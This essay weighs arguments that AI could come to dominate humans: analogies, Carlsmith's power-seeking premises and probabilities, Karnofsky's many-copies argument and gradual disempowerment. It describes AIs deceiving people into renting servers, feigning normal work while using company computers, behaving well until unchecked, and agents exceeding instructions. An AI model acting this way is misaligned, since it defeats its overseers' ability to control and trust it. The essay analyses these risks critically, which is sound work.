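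A mother usually prevails in any serious conflict with her child. A baby can get her out of bed at night, but a toddler who wants to play in the road does not get its way. The child is safe because she cares about it. Her care depends largely on drives that evolved because children carry their parents' genes, though custom and law also support it. AI inherits no such drives, so developers would have to create them, and Entrepreneur reported that Hinton did not know how. Children also grow up and become independent, whereas humans might have to depend on an AI mother forever.

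Employers often control experts who are cleverer than they are. A hospital's owner can dismiss a brilliant surgeon. This control comes from shared interests and the law, since the surgeon wants a salary and a good reputation, and could go to prison for fraud. An employer can also ask a second expert to check the first. Experts still sometimes cheat people who can't judge their work, as when a garage charges for repairs a car didn't need.

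An AI needs no salary and has no reason to fear prison. Its owner can delete it, a harsher penalty than dismissal. The owner can also have another AI check its work, although two copies of one model might miss the same faults. Hinton doesn't want people to rely on this kind of control. TechCentral.ie quotes him as calling for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. He apparently doubts that the threat of dismissal would work on an assistant far more intelligent than its boss.

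Voters control officials who know much more than they do about budgets and weapons. Elections give officials a reason to care what voters want. If a defeated president refuses to leave, courts can order the president out, and police and soldiers, who are mostly voters themselves, can enforce the order. If the army sides with the president, the voters lose control, however clever the president is. Similar arrangements could restrain an AI as long as people enforce them. They would be much less reliable if AIs replaced the police, soldiers and civil servants, because AIs would then be enforcing the rules against one another.

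Domestic animals mostly support Hinton's argument, since humans control dogs and cattle. Cats get food and shelter from a far more intelligent species and do little in return, but people still decide whether to neuter them, and their comfort depends on human affection, which may draw on the same inherited drives that make people care for babies. An AI would have no such affection for humans unless it learned it in training. Butler predicted that people would live like domestic animals. Developers are now trying to domesticate systems that may become more intelligent than they are, which no animal breeder has done.

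A parasite is a better counterexample. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a flatworm that needs to get inside a grazing animal. It infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. The fluke is surely no more intelligent than the ant, but it can interfere directly with the ant's body. Developers have even more direct access to an AI, since they can change any number inside it. However, natural selection had a very long time to fit the fluke to its host, while developers have worked on large AI models for only a few years and understand little of what those numbers do.

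The employers and voters in these examples are also nearly as intelligent as the people they control, so they don't show that the same methods would work on a superintelligence. But in the track record Hinton cites, the less intelligent side never built the other, so it is a poor guide to AI as well. The fate of the gorillas therefore can't show whether AI will escape human control. Someone who predicts that it will has to explain why AI would acquire goals that conflict with ours and how it would get past the people who train, test and power it. A case for humans staying in charge needs a reason to think those people would keep using their advantages even when that meant losing money or falling behind a rival. They could also give up those advantages without any AI being hostile, by handing over one decision after another because the AI decides better.

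## Can AI dominance be predicted without the comparison to other species?

Some arguments for AI dominance don't depend on how humans came to dominate other animals, so someone could reject the second species argument's claims about gorillas and still expect AI to dominate humans. Carlsmith expects trouble from AI systems that seek power, and Karnofsky expects it from the number of AI copies that companies could run. A group led by Jan Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence simply because companies and governments no longer need their work.

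### Carlsmith's six premises

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith compares humans with chimpanzees, but none of the premises of his main argument depends on the comparison. That argument is about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans to achieve its objectives, and understands fairly accurately what it would gain by having power over people. The table gives his six premises about the period up to 2070, with the probability he assigned to each if the ones above it are true. The last column has the answers of a group of superforecasters in May 2023, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

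| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
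| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith therefore put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He considered these numbers rough. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

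His reasons for the premises are about AI and the people who build it. Many valuable jobs involve planning, so companies will want systems that plan. Developers can select a system for behaviour they can measure, but they can't directly set or check its objectives. Power helps achieve most objectives, so a system with the wrong objectives may seek it. Some developers will be less careful than others, which puts pressure on the careful ones to take risks too.

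The first premise looks much more likely now than it did in 2021, since AI agents have solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Raising its probability to 100% and keeping the others unchanged would bring the overall probability to about 8%.

The weakest step is probably the one from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment. A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, yet the country's government remained intact. People also learn from disasters. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built far less nuclear power than they might have. Carlsmith accepts that similar corrections could contain misaligned AI, but he thinks they could fail if AI improved too quickly, if safer systems were much less useful, or if an AI behaved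 well until it no longer had to. The superforecasters gave this step a probability of 5%. Leaving out the final premise, which isn't needed to predict dominance, their figures multiply to about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

### Can a long chain of premises mislead?

Multiplying many probabilities can make a conclusion look too unlikely. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If six premises each deserved 95%, their product would be about 74%, but someone who gave each one 80% would get about 26%. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating each probability. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, some safeguards have failed, so further failures are more likely than they seem today. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise were false, for example if companies built dangerous systems out of curiosity,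 without strong incentives.

The superforecasters' answers may show some of this. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%. The gap is only suggestive, because a group's median answers need not multiply to its median overall estimate.

Soares objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring several conditions to hold together, whereas Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause it. On Soares's view, humanity stays in control only if several things all go right. If there are five, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe instead required five conditions,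 as in Carlsmith's kind of model, the same probabilities would make the chance of catastrophe only 33%.

A chain of premises can also make a conclusion look too likely, because a detailed story is easy to picture. Carlsmith worried that his argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that forecasts of this kind are usually wrong in ways nobody discussed. He added that most of the people he talked to about AI were his friends and colleagues, who were unusually worried about it. Using fewer premises wouldn't solve the problem, since a short argument can depend on the same assumptions without stating them. He also gave a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

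### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He asked readers to imagine a huge number of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would be right to worry about these humans even if they were no cleverer than people on Earth.

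His estimate of how many AIs there might be puts numbers on a point that Ngo also made, that training a model costs far more than running it. Karnofsky supposed that the first AI able to do everything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2036, would take 10³⁰ calculations to train, and would need 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The company that trained it could then use the same computers to run copies:

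$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

So it could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and could look for ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

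The result depends heavily on the two inputs:

| Calculations used in training | Copies for a year, at 10¹⁴ per second | Copies for a year, at 10¹⁵ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | about 320 million | about 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | about 3.2 million | about 320,000 |
| 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | about 3,200 |

Karnofsky points out that a later arrival date would make his figure larger. By the same reasoning, if developers reach human-level AI sooner and with less computing power than he assumed, they will have fewer copies at first. That number could then grow, because a large company has more computers than it uses to train one model.

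About 10,000 agents solved the fluids problem for OpenAI in 2026. Together they had roughly 100 years of running time, if they all ran throughout. Karnofsky's company would have about three million times as much, and its agents could do any remote job, not only mathematics. But one project is a poor measure of how many agents are running worldwide. The project does confirm that a company can put thousands of copies to work on one problem within days, which no employer could do with human experts.

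Karnofsky also expected scattered incidents of misbehaviour that would not make the world give up AI. OpenAI's agents did go beyond their instructions on government websites, and the company responded with a pause, but exceeding instructions is very different from joining a revolt.

His argument is weakest on why the copies would fight humans at all. He deliberately sets this question aside and assumes that AIs everywhere would, "for some weird reason", work together to overthrow humanity. If they didn't, most of the 300 million copies would be working for people and might help to stop the others. He responds to the idea of a balance of power between rival companies' AIs by again assuming that the AIs would side with one another. The experiments on cooperation among AI agents had mixed results, so such cooperation can't be taken for granted, though copies of one model might cooperate more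 easily than AIs from rival companies.

Another difficulty is that humans could destroy or switch off the data centres. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would first need a safe "headquarters". They might pay or deceive people into renting servers for them, or appear to do their normal work while using a company's computers for their own purposes. A large group could then grow in hiding. This is possible, but every step gives people a chance to notice, and having many copies would help the AIs only if the copies could stay running.

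### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. They argue in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
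3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system will spread to the others, as when a rich company lobbies for laws that make it richer.
6. Together, these changes could leave humans permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens.

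In this account, AI only has to do most jobs better or more cheaply than people. It doesn't have to want power or be a superintelligence. Competition would then push companies to put AI in charge, since a company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't. Butler expected machines to look after people because the machines would need them, and Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen once that need ended.

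Some of Kulveit and colleagues' evidence is economic. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can therefore buy what they want largely because someone pays them to work. But the workers' share stayed about the same as electricity and computers spread, which counts against the argument. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to other work, while AI could eventually do nearly all mental work.

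For states, they point to countries that live mainly on oil or similar income. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Governments also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI could replace them too. Oil states are a useful comparison, but the pattern doesn't always hold. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

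Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing the money, could shift the problem to the relationship between citizens and their government, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

A model from economics shows how people could lose out without any hostility. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining, in which the agreement maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Suppose humans and AI can produce 100 units together, and that without a deal humans would get *h* and the AI side *a*. If the two have equal bargaining power, humans receive

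$$h + \frac{100-h-a}{2}$$

If each side could get 20 alone, they split the 100 evenly. If the AI side learns to produce 70 alone, the human share falls from 50 to 25. If AI companies also buy up so much land and energy that humans would get nothing alone, the human share falls to 15. But the paper notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, so the gains would go to people.

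### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

This is also the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the Alignment Forum. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in charge. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own companies and land, and AI can invest on their behalf. If AIs own nothing, all the income goes to human owners. It also questions how a few dozen political leaders and company heads would lose power when they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen to them. Its guess is that complete disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

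In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a reader similarly thought that a concentration of power among humans, or plainly misaligned AI, was more likely than complete disempowerment. A co-author replied that the reader's assumption about AI rights would probably be the first to fail, and that if AIs could own property, not all the income would go to people. The reader was not persuaded and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. Another co-author, quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubted that loyal AI advisers would be enough. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to stop, or they might compete to make the most convincing threats. The co-author was unsure which would happen.

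Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that might slow the decline. People who saw their jobs and influence disappearing would probably organise, and the resulting conflict could change what happens. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, but fear that governments with AI police could prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that people who hand over decisions might keep the power to take them back, so handing them over is not enough to make disempowerment permanent. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain how people would lose that power.

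The argument is weakest where it moves from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. Kulveit and colleagues make a fairly strong case that ordinary workers and voters could lose influence, but a much weaker one that the people who own and direct the AI would lose it too. If those people stayed in charge, some humans would dominate the rest with AI's help, which would be a serious danger but not AI dominance.

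### How much of the second species argument is left?

The table compares the three arguments with the premises of the second species argument.

| Second species argument | Carlsmith | Karnofsky | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| A much more intelligent group generally comes to dominate | Replaced by a claim about capable systems that seek power | Replaced by a claim about numbers and resources | Not needed |
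| AI will be much more intelligent than humans | Weakened: better than the best people at some tasks that bring power | Weakened: about as capable as people | Weakened: better or cheaper at most jobs |
| AI will have aims that conflict with human aims | Kept, with reasons | Assumed | Not needed |
| Nothing will hold AI back | Kept, with reasons | Kept, with examples of how AIs might avoid shutdown | Replaced by a claim that competition leads people to hand over control |
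| New premises | Useful systems will often be unsafe, and people will use them anyway | Copies will be cheap and will work together | Institutions serve people mainly because they need them |

All three replace a broad rule about intelligence with claims that researchers can check more directly. Researchers can measure what it costs to run a copy of an AI system, how often AI systems exceed their instructions, and what share of income goes to workers, none of which can be learned by comparing humans with gorillas.

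The arguments also predict slightly different outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI that actively exercises power over humans, AI that undermines their ability to get what they want, and AI that plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. Carlsmith and Karnofsky mostly worry about the first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which humans no longer decide much, but in which perhaps no AI has wishes that prevail over theirs.

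The risks cannot simply be added together, because Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's scenarios overlap: both require misaligned AI. Gradual disempowerment would add to Carlsmith's figure, which leaves out scenarios without power-seeking. A reliable way to give AI the goals its developers intended would remove most of the danger that Carlsmith and Karnofsky describe, but companies would still have the same reasons to replace their workers.
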